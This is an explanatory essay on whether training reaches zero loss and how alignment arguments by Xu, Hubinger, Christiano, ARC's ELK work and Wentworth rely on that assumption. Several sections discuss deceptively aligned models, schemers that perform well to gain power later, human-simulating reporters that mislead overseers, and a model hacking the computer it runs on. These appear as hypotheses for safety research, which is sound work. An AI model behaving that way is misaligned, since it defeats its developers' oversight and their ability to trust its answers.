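# Does training reach zero loss, and how much do AI safety arguments depend on it?

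## What does it mean for a model to reach zero loss?

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs come close to the ones its developers want. It adjusts them to reduce the loss, a penalty that is larger for worse outputs. The training loss is the average penalty over the network's training examples. A model with zero training loss fits those examples perfectly.

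AI safety researchers want to know what kind of model a training process will produce, and in particular whether a capable model will do what its developers intended or only appear to. Because there are so many possible models, they often start by discarding every model that does not fit the data perfectly, then compare the rest. In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, Mark Xu considers training "in the limit", where it reaches zero loss, and asks how many of the resulting models are deceptive, meaning that they behave well only as a means to some other goal. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger also considers mostly models with zero loss on the dataset. If real training stops short of zero loss, this approach may discard the model that training produces.

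### Gradient descent and the choice among perfect fits

Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. The training program works out, for each weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats. (The "SGD" in Xu's title is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the direction from a random handful of examples at each step.)

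*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that takes a four-pixel picture and produces raw scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The usual loss for such a model is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, measured in nats. The loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37 nats, if the picture shows a chicken, and −ln 0.10, or about 2.30 nats, if it shows a dog.

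For the chicken, the gradient with respect to each score is the probability minus the target: 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. A step against the gradient raises the chicken score and lowers the other two. Subtracting the gradient from the scores raises the chicken's probability to 0.78, with a loss of 0.25. Real training applies the same idea to the weights that produce the scores.

Developers want a low loss on fresh data, meaning new examples from the same source, and a low training loss does not guarantee it. For example, a lookup table could store a thousand labelled photos of clothing in ten categories and pick a category at random for any other photo. It would make no mistakes on the stored photos but get about nine in ten new ones wrong. Neural networks can show a milder version of this. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*,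 describe a first stage in which both losses fall, the training loss faster, and a later stage in which the loss on fresh data rises while the training loss keeps falling toward zero.

Many different models can fit the same data perfectly. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example perfectly, such as (1, 1), (2, 0) or (5, −3). On a new input of (1, 0), these three models output 1, 2 and 5. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from weights of zero, ends at (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal and so every step moves both weights by the same amount. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that, on problems of this type, gradient descent from zero weights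 finds the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest Euclidean norm.

A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some models over others that fit equally well. It depends on the details of the method, and Soudry and colleagues stress that a different optimiser, such as Adam, would change it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* gives an example that doesn't involve gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. It has zero training error however distance is measured, but its predictions on new inputs depend on the measure used. When all the candidate models fit perfectly, only inductive bias determines which one training produces, so safety arguments that start from zero loss are mostly about inductive bias.

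### Why cross-entropy never quite reaches zero

The squared error in the two-weight example does reach zero exactly. Cross-entropy does not. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 still pays −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats, and at 0.9999 it pays 0.0001. A loss of exactly zero would take a probability of exactly 1, and softmax cannot produce one from finite scores: the exponential of any finite number is positive, so every wrong answer keeps some sliver of probability. (A computer may round the result and print 0.0.)

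Training can still push the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Doubling the scores in the chicken example lowers the loss from 0.37 to 0.11, and multiplying the original scores by ten lowers it to about 0.000006, without changing the ranking of the answers. As long as some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, larger multiples of those weights bring the loss closer to zero, though it never reaches it. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) points out that there are in general infinitely many directions in which the weights can grow to do this, so inductive bias also influences which direction they take.

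Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes, but very slowly. After *t* steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, while for almost all datasets the distance from the widest-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log *t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold but the remaining distance only by about half. The loss can thus be negligible while gradient descent is still moving from one good fit toward another. The proof covers only linear models and one restricted case of a deep network, so for large networks it is only a warning that the same could happen.

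### Where a floor comes from

Identical inputs with different labels are a more serious obstacle to zero loss. The model gives the same probabilities each time it sees the same input, so it cannot assign probability 1 to each of the different labels.

Take a fair coin and a model with no information about the flip. If it gives heads a probability of 0.5, it pays −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats per flip, however the coin lands. If it gives heads 0.99, it pays 0.01 nats on half the flips and 4.61 on the other half, an average of 2.31. More generally, if a label turns up with frequency *p* and the model gives it probability *q*, the average loss is

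−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's distribution *q* equals the true distribution *p*, where it equals the entropy of the label. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photo that has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt. The best possible model assigns exactly those probabilities and has an expected loss of 0.673 nats.

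The irreducible loss is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have on fresh data, because the data are partly random. Ishida and colleagues call this the Bayes risk and define it as the lowest risk over all functions from inputs to outputs, whether or not any network could represent them. The excess loss is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the irreducible loss. For the coin model that gives heads a probability of 0.99, the irreducible loss is 0.69 nats and the excess loss is 1.61 nats. Text also has an irreducible loss, because different words can follow the same opening, and researchers have tried to measure it for language models.

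Whether the floor limits the training loss depends on whether inputs repeat. If a system learns to predict cancer from MRI scans, each scan contains so many pixels that the same image will probably never occur twice in a real dataset, so a large enough network can learn the correct diagnosis for every scan it has seen. With unlimited data, images would recur, sometimes with different diagnoses, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer. The system could then do no better than learn how often each image comes from a patient with the disease.

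A model with zero loss must be right on every input only if each input has one correct label. Only then does it stop mattering how common each input is. Otherwise, the right prediction is how often each label occurs for that input, and a model that learned these frequencies in one hospital can be wrong in another where the disease is rarer. Even scans that differ slightly can create this conflict if their labels differ and the learner treats the scans as the same.

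"Zero loss" can mean zero loss on a finite training set, which a network may reach by memorising, or zero loss on unlimited data, which is impossible wherever the labels are partly random. For unlimited data, a sensible substitute is zero excess loss, meaning that the model predicts as well as any predictor could.

### Zero error, zero loss, the floor and convergence

People often run four different states together, and a model can be in one of them without being in the next.

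Zero training error means that the model's top-ranked answer is correct on every training example, even if the model gives that answer a low probability. A model that always gives the right category a probability of 0.4 and two rivals 0.3 each has zero training error and a loss of 0.92 nats. Ishida and colleagues use this difference to keep the training loss above zero deliberately. They choose a small positive level *b*, which they call the flood level, and replace the loss *J* with |*J* − *b*| + *b*. Training proceeds as usual until the loss falls below *b*, when the gradient changes sign and pushes the loss back up. The model can go on classifying every training example correctly while its training loss stays near *b*.

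Research papers also blur this distinction. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) introduced the phrase "terminal phase of training" for the period after a network reaches zero error, while the loss is still falling. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) defines the same phrase as the period that starts when the training loss is zero, which, taken literally, never happens under cross-entropy.

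A model with zero or effectively zero training loss does not necessarily have the lowest achievable loss on new data. For example, a network trained to predict the results of a hundred numbered coin flips from their numbers can memorise them all, because no input repeats. With enough training, its loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. But memorising those results doesn't help it predict the next hundred flips. If it stays 99% confident, its average loss on them is 2.31 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that always answers 0.5.

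A model can reach the lowest achievable loss without having converged, which means that further training would still change its loss appreciably. Suppose the coin network starts out giving heads a probability of 0.5 on every flip. Its loss on fresh flips is already the lowest achievable before training begins. As training lowers its loss on the training flips from 0.69 towards zero, its predictions on fresh flips will get worse.

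Training can converge at any level of loss. UBC's *optimization*, a set of university lecture notes, proves that on a smooth function, gradient descent with small enough steps lowers the loss at every step unless the gradient is zero. If the function is convex (bowl-shaped), a zero gradient means the loss is at its lowest point. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so a zero gradient may mark only a local low point, with lower ones elsewhere. A model may also be too simple to reach the irreducible loss. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. The switches determine the label, so the irreducible loss is zero. But a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary can do no better than answer 0.5 every time, so it converges at 0.693 nats, all of which is excess loss.

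### Stopping before convergence

Developers often deliberately end training before convergence, which is called early stopping. In the standard method, as *GRADSTOP* (2025) describes it, they set some data aside for validation and stop when the loss on that data stops decreasing. *Dive into Deep Learning* adds a "patience" rule, under which training ends only after the validation error has failed to improve by some small amount for several passes through the data. Developers stop early because long runs on many processors are expensive and because it can reduce overfitting. When some labels are wrong, networks tend to fit the correct ones first and memorise the wrong ones later, so stopping at the right time keeps most of the useful learning and avoids fitting the errors. When the labels are correct and the classes are distinct, *Dive into Deep Learning* reports that early stopping does little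 to improve accuracy on new data.

Whether it is best to stop training at zero error, or just after it, is unsettled. Ishida and colleagues found that training further towards zero loss made networks overconfident and worse on test data, and that flooding helped. They also consider early stopping unreliable, because the best moment to stop varies with the randomness of each run. According to Soudry and colleagues, continuing can help because the margin can keep widening, and classification on new data can keep improving, even while the validation loss rises. This is possible because a few confident mistakes can raise the average loss even as the number of mistakes falls.

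Stopping training early may, by design, leave a model with a training loss clearly above zero. This is awkward for safety arguments that consider only models that fit the training data perfectly, because they would exclude such a model.

### What takes the place of zero loss in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model acts and a reward scores the result, without a correct answer being supplied for each input. The training code usually contains a "loss", but OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the AI company's teaching material, warns readers not to treat it as a measure of performance. In the simplest method, the program samples actions from the current model and multiplies the log-probability of each action by the total reward of its episode. The loss is minus the average of these products. An action from an episode with a reward of −1 contributes the logarithm of its own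 probability, which falls without limit as that probability goes to zero, so a loss of zero has no special meaning. Training repeatedly on one old batch can steadily lower the loss while the model's performance collapses. OpenAI advises watching only the average return, where the return is the total reward of an episode.

The counterpart of zero loss is therefore maximal reward, meaning the most that any strategy could earn on average. Like the floor on loss, this maximum may fall well short of a perfect score. For example, an agent that earns 1 point for each coin flip it calls correctly can average at most half a point per flip.

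The filtering argument carries over with that substitution. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* examines which "cognitive patterns", roughly the motivations behind an AI's behaviour, contribute most to their own selection during training. Its candidates include a model that wants reward for its own sake and a schemer that performs well now to gain power later. All the optimal patterns produce the same behaviour in training, so observing that behaviour cannot distinguish them, but they may lead to very different behaviour once the model is in use. A footnote adds that there must be a unique optimum. If several behaviours earn the same maximal reward, two models with different motivations can behave differently even in training while both earn that reward.

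## Why do analyses of safe training assume zero loss?

Discarding every model that does not fit the data perfectly is most useful when the remaining models behave alike in training but differently afterwards. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes such a case in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He imagines training an AI to do some task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about what is happening in the world. People write the training answers, but only to questions they can answer reliably. The hope is that the AI will then report whatever it knows, including things no person could have found out. For example, if it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger.

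An honest model would do this, because it answers by reporting what it has worked out about the world. But a human-imitating model, which answers by predicting what a human would say, would also do well in training. Christiano calls the first the intended policy and the second the instrumental policy, a term that covers any model that answers well only because doing so lowers its loss. Suppose each model watches several days of video and has to predict what Alice will do tonight. On most evenings they give the same answers. But if they can tell that someone will blackmail Alice in a way that human viewers would miss, the honest model reports the blackmail when asked and the human-imitating model denies it.

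Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the human-imitating model. The training answers may contain predictable mistakes, which only the human-imitating model would reproduce. And an AI that already has to predict people for its main task can reuse that ability to answer questions, whereas an honest model needs extra machinery to put its own conclusions into words. His proposed training method would first remove the human-imitating model's advantage of being simpler, then give the honest model an advantage of its own, and finally keep mistaken training answers from counting against the honest model.

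### How zero loss takes the data out of the comparison

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger restates the problem in a form he can calculate with. Both of his models take an input, such as a video, and a question. A world model supplies basic statements about the situation, and both models deduce further statements from them. The honest model, M⁺, translates the question into its internal language, looks up the answer among its deductions and translates it back. The human-imitating model, M⁻, looks for a deduction about what a human would reply and repeats that reply. It can treat the question as a string of characters, without interpreting it.

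Hubinger then supposes that training finds whichever model is most probable given the data. This requires a prior, which gives each model a probability before any data come in and stands in for inductive bias. By Bayes' rule, for a dataset D,

*p*(M⁺ | D) / *p*(M⁻ | D) = [*p*(M⁺) / *p*(M⁻)] × [*p*(D | M⁺) / *p*(D | M⁻)].

The last fraction compares how well the two models fit the data. With cross-entropy loss, the probability that a model gives to all the training answers together is *e* raised to minus its total loss, so a model with zero loss gives them a probability of 1. If both models have zero loss, the fraction equals 1 and drops out. A million more examples would make no difference, as long as both models still answered them all perfectly. Only the prior decides between them. (Any two equal losses would cancel in the same way. Zero is convenient because two models that both fit perfectly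 must share it.)

Hubinger defends the assumption in a footnote. He calls it "somewhat questionable if we don't expect to train to convergence", but he considers it plausible, says it makes the analysis a lot easier, and does not expect it to hide major issues. The assumption does simplify his formula, which would otherwise require estimates of both models' losses as well as their priors. He gives no argument for the other two claims. His wording also links zero loss to convergence, although training can converge at any level of loss.

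In a later exchange, Hubinger gave a more general defence. He argued that gradient descent selects models by some combination of low loss and inductive bias, and that nobody knows the exact trade-off. It is easier to hold the loss fixed and ask which model the inductive bias favours, or to hold the inductive bias fixed and ask which model has the lowest loss, and he argued that the answers to these easier problems are evidence about the combined one. The fixed loss need not be zero, and he suggested using the performance one expects of powerful future models. Alex Turner, who had criticised the way alignment researchers reason about loss, denied that anyone knows that gradient descent selects on such a combination, at least in the sense the argument needs.

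### How honest answering could pay for itself

A common prior is the simplicity prior, under which each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its probability. In Christiano's illustration, which uses invented numbers, both models need the same world model, which takes a trillion bits to describe. The honest model needs another 10,000 bits to translate between the world model and natural language, while the human-imitating model needs only 1,000 to look up the predicted human reply. The human-imitating model is therefore 2^9,000 times more probable under the prior, and if both models have zero loss, no amount of data will change that ratio.

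Hubinger is less sure that the gap exists. A world model that includes people must already contain a lot of information about language, and he thinks it very plausible that an honest model could reuse enough of it to close the gap. But the world model might represent people neuron by neuron, with no easy way to work out what their words mean. Or it might contain a usable account of how people put thoughts into words. The simplest option would then be to copy the whole account, including people's biases, and the supposedly honest model would make the same mistakes as the one that imitates humans. He assumes for the rest of his analysis that the gap exists.

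Christiano's first step tries to close it by using the honest model's knowledge of language for two purposes. The network has two outputs, or heads, one that answers honestly and one that imitates humans. In the idealised version, training first draws at random both heads and the part of the world model that contains nothing about how people answer questions. It then draws the rest of the world model, including its model of humans, and keeps redrawing this part until the two heads agree on every training question.

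To see why redrawing helps, suppose there are eight equally likely ways to fill in the human model, and only one is correct.

- **Two human-imitating heads.** Say this network has a prior probability of 1/2. Its heads always agree, so the first draw stands, and the probability of getting this network with the correct human model is 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.
- **One honest and one human-imitating head.** This network is more complex, so say its prior probability is 1/16. Its heads agree only if the people in its world model use language correctly, which here means only if the human model is correct. A single draw would give a probability of 1/16 × 1/8 = 1/128. Redrawing until the heads agree always ends at the correct human model, so the probability is 1/16.

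The honest head made the second network eight times less probable, and the redrawing made up for exactly that.

In Christiano's example, the two heads and half of the world model take *N*/2 + 11,000 bits to specify, and the other half takes *N*/2. If only one in 2^10,000 random human models uses language correctly, requiring the heads to agree saves 10,000 bits. The total falls to *N* + 1,000, the same as for the human-imitating model. He expects a tie at best from this step, because the saving can at most offset the bits needed for the honest head. The saving would be smaller if people in randomly drawn worlds tended to use language correctly, since agreement would then rule out fewer of them.

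The second step is meant to break the tie by labelling the data in two ways. In the simple process, a person in the scene answers the question. In the complex process, the developers collect camera footage, many people's answers and help from other AI systems before they settle on an answer. The two heads have to agree only on a small dataset where the simple process gets everything right. The head that gives the network's answers must also fit a larger dataset, which includes some cases where the simple process goes wrong and the complex one catches the mistake. Christiano supposes that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits and predicting the complex one takes 2,000. The main combinations then compare as follows:

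| Head that gives the answers | Other head | Bits on top of the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts the simple process | 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts the complex process | 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 |
| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the complex process | 2,000 |
| Predicts the simple process | Any | Excluded, because it gets some answers wrong |

The combination that fits the data using the fewest bits gives honest answers. This conclusion requires several strong assumptions, including that chance agreement between a head predicting the complex process and one predicting the simple process would save fewer than 1,000 bits. It also depends on a strict standard of fit. A head that predicts the simple process is ruled out only because it gets some answers in the larger dataset wrong, and training that tolerated those errors might keep it.

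### Attacking the prior

Hubinger tests the first step with a contest. A defender proposes a prior and a way to build the honest model. An attacker then looks for a model that the prior favours but that behaves differently. The attacker's model normally has to fit the training data too, so the contest depends only on the prior.

Hubinger replaces one of the two heads with a check to make attacks easier to see. A network can specify any condition, and the second stage redraws the remaining parameters until they meet that condition on every training input. Only the bits needed to state the condition count against the network, and whatever the condition determines adds nothing to that count. The honest model's condition is that honest answers match predicted human answers, but an attacker can choose a condition that saves more bits.

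For example, the attacker can move the whole world model into the second stage and require it to be logically consistent. The defender can add the same requirement to the honest model. But the two conditions may determine some of the same information, and then the honest head no longer fully offsets the complexity it adds.

Hubinger thinks a different attack is probably the most damaging to the original proposal. The attacker splits each training input into two parts and requires the world model to predict one part from the other with certainty. This condition is short to state, but it may determine most of the world model, including everything about natural language, which would leave little for the honest head to save.

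That attack works because the condition applies specifically to the training data, so Hubinger tries checking it on all possible inputs instead. But people get some questions wrong, and an honest head should not have to agree with them there, so the condition must cover only questions that the human should be able to understand. This allows what Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains", where a human model that understands nothing meets the condition trivially because the condition no longer covers any questions.

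A network with such a human model cannot predict the human answers in the dataset, so Hubinger does not count it as an ordinary attack, though he describes a variant that understands people just well enough to fit the data. Such a network still ruins the proposal, because the saving from redrawing depends on how rarely a human model drawn at random, without regard to the training data, meets the condition. If very simple human models meet it, the saving disappears.

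Other attacks work because zero loss constrains a model only on the dataset. An attacker can fill in people who never let some complicated event happen, such as a person living for a million years. The world model is then simpler because it doesn't need to cover what people would do in that event. It still fits the data as long as the data don't include the event.

Hubinger does not find a prior that withstands every attack, but he sketches several partial fixes. One of them changes how the human model enters the calculation, which doubles the complexity penalty for avoiding an event, and he suspects that repeating the procedure could increase the penalty further. His comparison never includes a model that answers 99% of the training questions correctly, although a real training run might well stop at such a model.

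### Why the training answers must contain no errors

The honest and human-imitating models can both have zero loss only if the people who write the training answers make no mistakes that the AI could notice. Suppose a person miscounts the chairs in a room because one is out of sight. If the AI knows about the hidden chair and can foresee the miscount, the honest model is penalised for giving the right number, while the human-imitating model gives the person's wrong number and isn't penalised. A filter that keeps only models with zero loss would discard the honest model after this single mistake, however strongly the prior favoured it. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point with a list of answers marked true or false, where one wrong mark is enough to make the list fit "say what the questioner believes" but not "tell the truth".

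Less strict training would only delay the problem. Christiano points out that even a small advantage in fit will outweigh the prior if the dataset is large enough.

He doubts that anyone can produce a dataset without errors, so he aims for answers with no errors that the model can identify. If the AI doesn't know about the hidden chair either, both models give the same wrong number and the mistake does no harm. To get closer to this standard, he would have people compare pairs of answers, and he would use only the comparisons they feel confident about. He would also ask the AI to explain how these people might have gone wrong, and avoid collecting data where adversaries are trying to mislead them.

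Some questions have no single honest answer, which makes perfect fit even harder. A commenter on Hubinger's analysis gave the example of asking how to design a chair. Many replies would be true, and a model that reliably picked the same one as a particular person would have to do something close to predicting that person. Christiano replied that he would ask people whether one answer is much worse than another, rather than train the model to match human answers. He would also loosen the requirement that the two heads agree exactly. Hubinger preferred to train on narrow questions where both models agree, and to rely on the honest model to generalise to open ones.

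### Drawing programs until one performs perfectly

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, developed the problem further under the name Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK). In ELK, one AI predicts what cameras will show, for instance in a room that holds a diamond, and a second AI, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening there. ARC calls an honest reporter a direct translator and one that imitates a human a human simulator. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for ways to get the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them.

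One proposal outside that summary would grade the reporter against a series of a hundred increasingly capable human judges. Its proposer doubted that the reporter could learn to simulate the strongest judge without seeing the information that judge relied on. A respondent suggested imagining training as a random search that draws reporters from a giant barrel, throws back every one that does not perform perfectly in training, and keeps the first that does. A reporter that happened to simulate the strongest judge would pass. The respondent acknowledged that gradient descent does not work this way, but left it to the proposer to show that gradient descent would never find such a reporter.

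The barrel is Hubinger's zero-loss assumption in another form, because the search ends only when it finds a reporter that performs perfectly. Suppose three reporters in a million are honest and perform perfectly, and nine in a million are human simulators that perform perfectly. The search then ends with an honest reporter a quarter of the time. The other reporters, including honest ones that are nearly perfect, don't affect this probability.

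The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered many of the prize proposals by describing bad reporters that would score as well as an honest one and be simpler. Some entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and hacked the camera, so they suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a human simulator could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the footage. Others suggested penalising reporters that would help another AI to predict human behaviour. ARC answered with a human simulator whose workings are so scrambled that nobody could adapt it to any other use.

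In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano explains why he accepts such artificial cases. He wants a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story in which the AI ends up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. One such story is enough to reject a method, and finding one is often faster than working out what real networks learn. He answers the objection that his imagined models are unrealistically simple by arguing that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning.

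Zero loss is a fairly mild assumption when the aim is to reject a method. If training could plausibly reach zero loss, failing there is enough to rule the method out. The assumption is much stronger when the aim is to show that a method works, because a method that is safe for perfectly trained models may not be safe for imperfectly trained ones. Christiano also rejects stories that contradict known facts. He once dropped one in which an AI simulates physics in full detail, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. The same rule would exclude a story that needs perfect training if real training never came close to it.

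The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since described a plan that does not require perfection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC proposes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

### Perfect training and infinite data

Hubinger's definition of outer alignment in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) already assumed perfect training. He calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is intent aligned, meaning roughly that it isn't trying to do anything people would judge to be bad. According to a footnote, such a model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters, which in reinforcement learning means that it follows the best possible strategy in the environment it actually experiences.

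In the same terminology, inner alignment is a property of mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. A mesa-optimiser is inner aligned if pursuing its own objective without mistakes would not lead to bad results, as judged by the training objective. The two terms separate the question of whether the training objective is good from whether the model has learned to pursue it.

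Training a model to match human answers would probably fail the outer alignment test. With infinite data, people would make mistakes somewhere, and on those mistakes the human-imitating model would have the optimal loss while the honest model would not. Christiano similarly warns that if we collected flawed answers indefinitely, we would end up with the human-imitating model however good training's inductive bias was.

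John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, drew a stronger conclusion in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). He called an objective outer aligned if any system that performs well on it in training also performs well in use. If training produces a harmful model that is optimal in training, the objective gives a harmful model the highest possible score, so it was not outer aligned. If the harmful model is not optimal, training failed to find a higher-scoring one. When the objective is outer aligned, inner alignment failures can therefore come only from imperfect optimisation. For this reason, Wentworth called inner alignment "a conceptually easy problem", though hard in practice because perfect optimisation is computationally hard.

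He illustrates the difference with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction. Our ancestors had no birth control, so wanting it did not reduce their fertility. He therefore blames the change of environment and counts the desire for birth control as an outer alignment failure. Masturbation was always available and probably wasted some effort, so a more thorough optimiser would have removed the urge. He counts the urge's survival as a true inner alignment failure.

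If Wentworth's inference held for training loss, then assuming zero loss would assume the inner alignment problem away. Hubinger replied that his definition concerns only the objective, and that by infinite data he meant every input the model receives, in deployment as well as in training. A deceptive model must misbehave on some input, so it cannot be optimal on all of them. He therefore always classes deception as an inner alignment failure. But a deceptive model can behave perfectly on a finite training set. Another commenter objected that a model could give the correct output for every input while hacking the computer it runs on. Hubinger answered that he counts such side effects as part of the output.

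Wentworth also doubted that infinite data would remove the problem of generalisation, because the frequency of each label may change once the model is in use, as in the MRI example. In a later update to his post, he attributed much of the disagreement to different definitions. The revised argument needs outer alignment, full optimisation and no generalisation error to conclude that a system is aligned. Zero training loss guarantees only full optimisation. The honest and human-imitating models can both reach zero loss, but they will still give different answers about whether someone is blackmailing Alice.

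## When do neural networks fit their training data perfectly?

Large neural networks get very close to zero loss when they are trained for many passes over a small labelled dataset, as image classifiers often are. Most of what researchers know about perfect fits comes from this setting. Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset is closer to this setting than pretraining is, because pretraining involves few passes over the same text.

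### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much such networks can memorise. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, and gave every picture a random label. A frog might become a "truck", and nothing in the picture would help a network to predict that. Each picture kept its random label throughout training. They also trained the same networks on the true labels. These results are for networks trained without regularisers, the usual devices against overfitting:

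| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Accuracy on new pictures, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 50.5% |

After training on random labels, the networks got about 10% of new pictures right, no better than guessing. Memorising the labels took only a small multiple of the usual training time, with no change to the training settings. The networks could also fit pictures made of random pixels. They began to fit these sooner than real pictures with random labels, perhaps because two random pictures differ more than two photos of the same kind of thing, such as frogs.

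ImageNet is much larger, with 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. When its labels were randomised, a network called Inception V3 reached 95.2% training accuracy. On the true labels, without regularisers, it reached 99.5% but got only 59.8% of new pictures right. Standard regularisers raised its accuracy on new pictures to 77.8% but lowered its training accuracy to 92.2%, so the version a developer would choose got about one in thirteen training pictures wrong.

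Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any chosen outputs for *n* distinct inputs of *d* numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 pictures, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as their smallest network had. They constructed the weights without training, so the proof does not show that gradient descent would find them.

The networks that memorised random labels had the same size and design as the ones that did well on new pictures, so a limited capacity to memorise cannot explain why networks generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle why perfect fits are harmless.

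### What the convergence theorems prove

In 2018, several groups proved that gradient descent finds a perfect fit if the network is wide enough. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on the squared error. They trained only the first layer and assumed that no input is a multiple of another.

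Their proof follows the network's predictions instead of its weights. If *u* is the list of predictions on the *n* training examples and *y* is the list of targets, then under gradient descent with very small steps,

d*u*/d*t* = *H*(*y* − *u*).

Each entry of the matrix *H* gives the effect that an error on one example has on the prediction for another. The argument then has three steps:

1. At a random starting point, *H* almost certainly has only positive eigenvalues, so every pattern of errors shrinks.
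2. In a very wide network, each hidden unit has to change only slightly to correct the predictions.
3. Because the units barely change, *H* barely changes either, and the errors go on shrinking exponentially until they are as small as one likes.

The guarantee requires the number of hidden units to grow like *n*⁶, where *n* is the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so *n*⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸, but the hidden layers in Zhang's simplest networks had 512 units each.

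Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to networks with many layers, including the convolutional and residual designs common in image recognition. They proved that gradient descent reaches 100% training accuracy if all inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. The required width is a polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of that distance. They acknowledge that the polynomial is very large and may not apply to practical networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists the same problem among its limitations, and adds that its analysis does not cover the loss on new data.

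These theorems put almost no conditions on the labels, so they apply to random labels as well as true ones. They show that training can reach a perfect fit, but a safety argument also depends on which perfect fit training reaches. Du and colleagues note that training only the first layer and training only the output layer can both reach zero loss but produce networks that compute different functions.

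### Why cross-entropy falls as 1/*t*

The exponential decrease holds for squared error, but cross-entropy falls much more slowly. Suppose a classifier has a single weight *w*, and on its only training example it gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−*w*). Its loss is ln(1 + *e*^−*w*), which is very close to *e*^−*w* once *w* is above 3 or so.

1. The slope of *e*^−*w* is −*e*^−*w*, so with a step size of 1, each step raises *w* by *e*^−*w*. The smaller the loss, the smaller the step.
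2. Raising *w* by a small amount multiplies *e*^*w* by one plus that amount. Here that adds *e*^*w* × *e*^−*w* = 1, so *e*^*w* grows by about 1 at every step.
3. After *t* steps, *e*^*w* is therefore about *t*. The weight is about ln *t* and the loss is about 1/*t*.

After a thousand steps, the weight is about 6.9 and the loss is 0.001. After a million steps, the weight has only doubled, to 13.8, and the loss is 0.000001. Reducing the loss by another factor of ten always takes ten times as many steps.

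In the linear classifiers that Soudry and colleagues studied, the weights also grow like ln *t*. The examples closest to the boundary between the classes eventually dominate the gradient. If an example is twice as far from the boundary as the closest ones, its loss falls like 1/*t*² instead of 1/*t*, so its influence soon becomes negligible. This is why the weights slowly turn towards the direction with the widest margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extended the widest-margin result to large constant step sizes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents the theory in this form.

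Soudry and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they trained a deep network on CIFAR-10. Its training loss fell from 0.1 after 50 epochs (passes through the data) to 0.002 after 400 and 0.00003 after 4,000, while the norm of the weights roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5.

Weight decay, a common regulariser that penalises large weights, stops this growth. In the single-weight example with an added penalty of 0.0005*w*², training converges to a weight of about 5.2, where the loss is about 0.005 rather than zero.

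### The interpolation threshold and double descent

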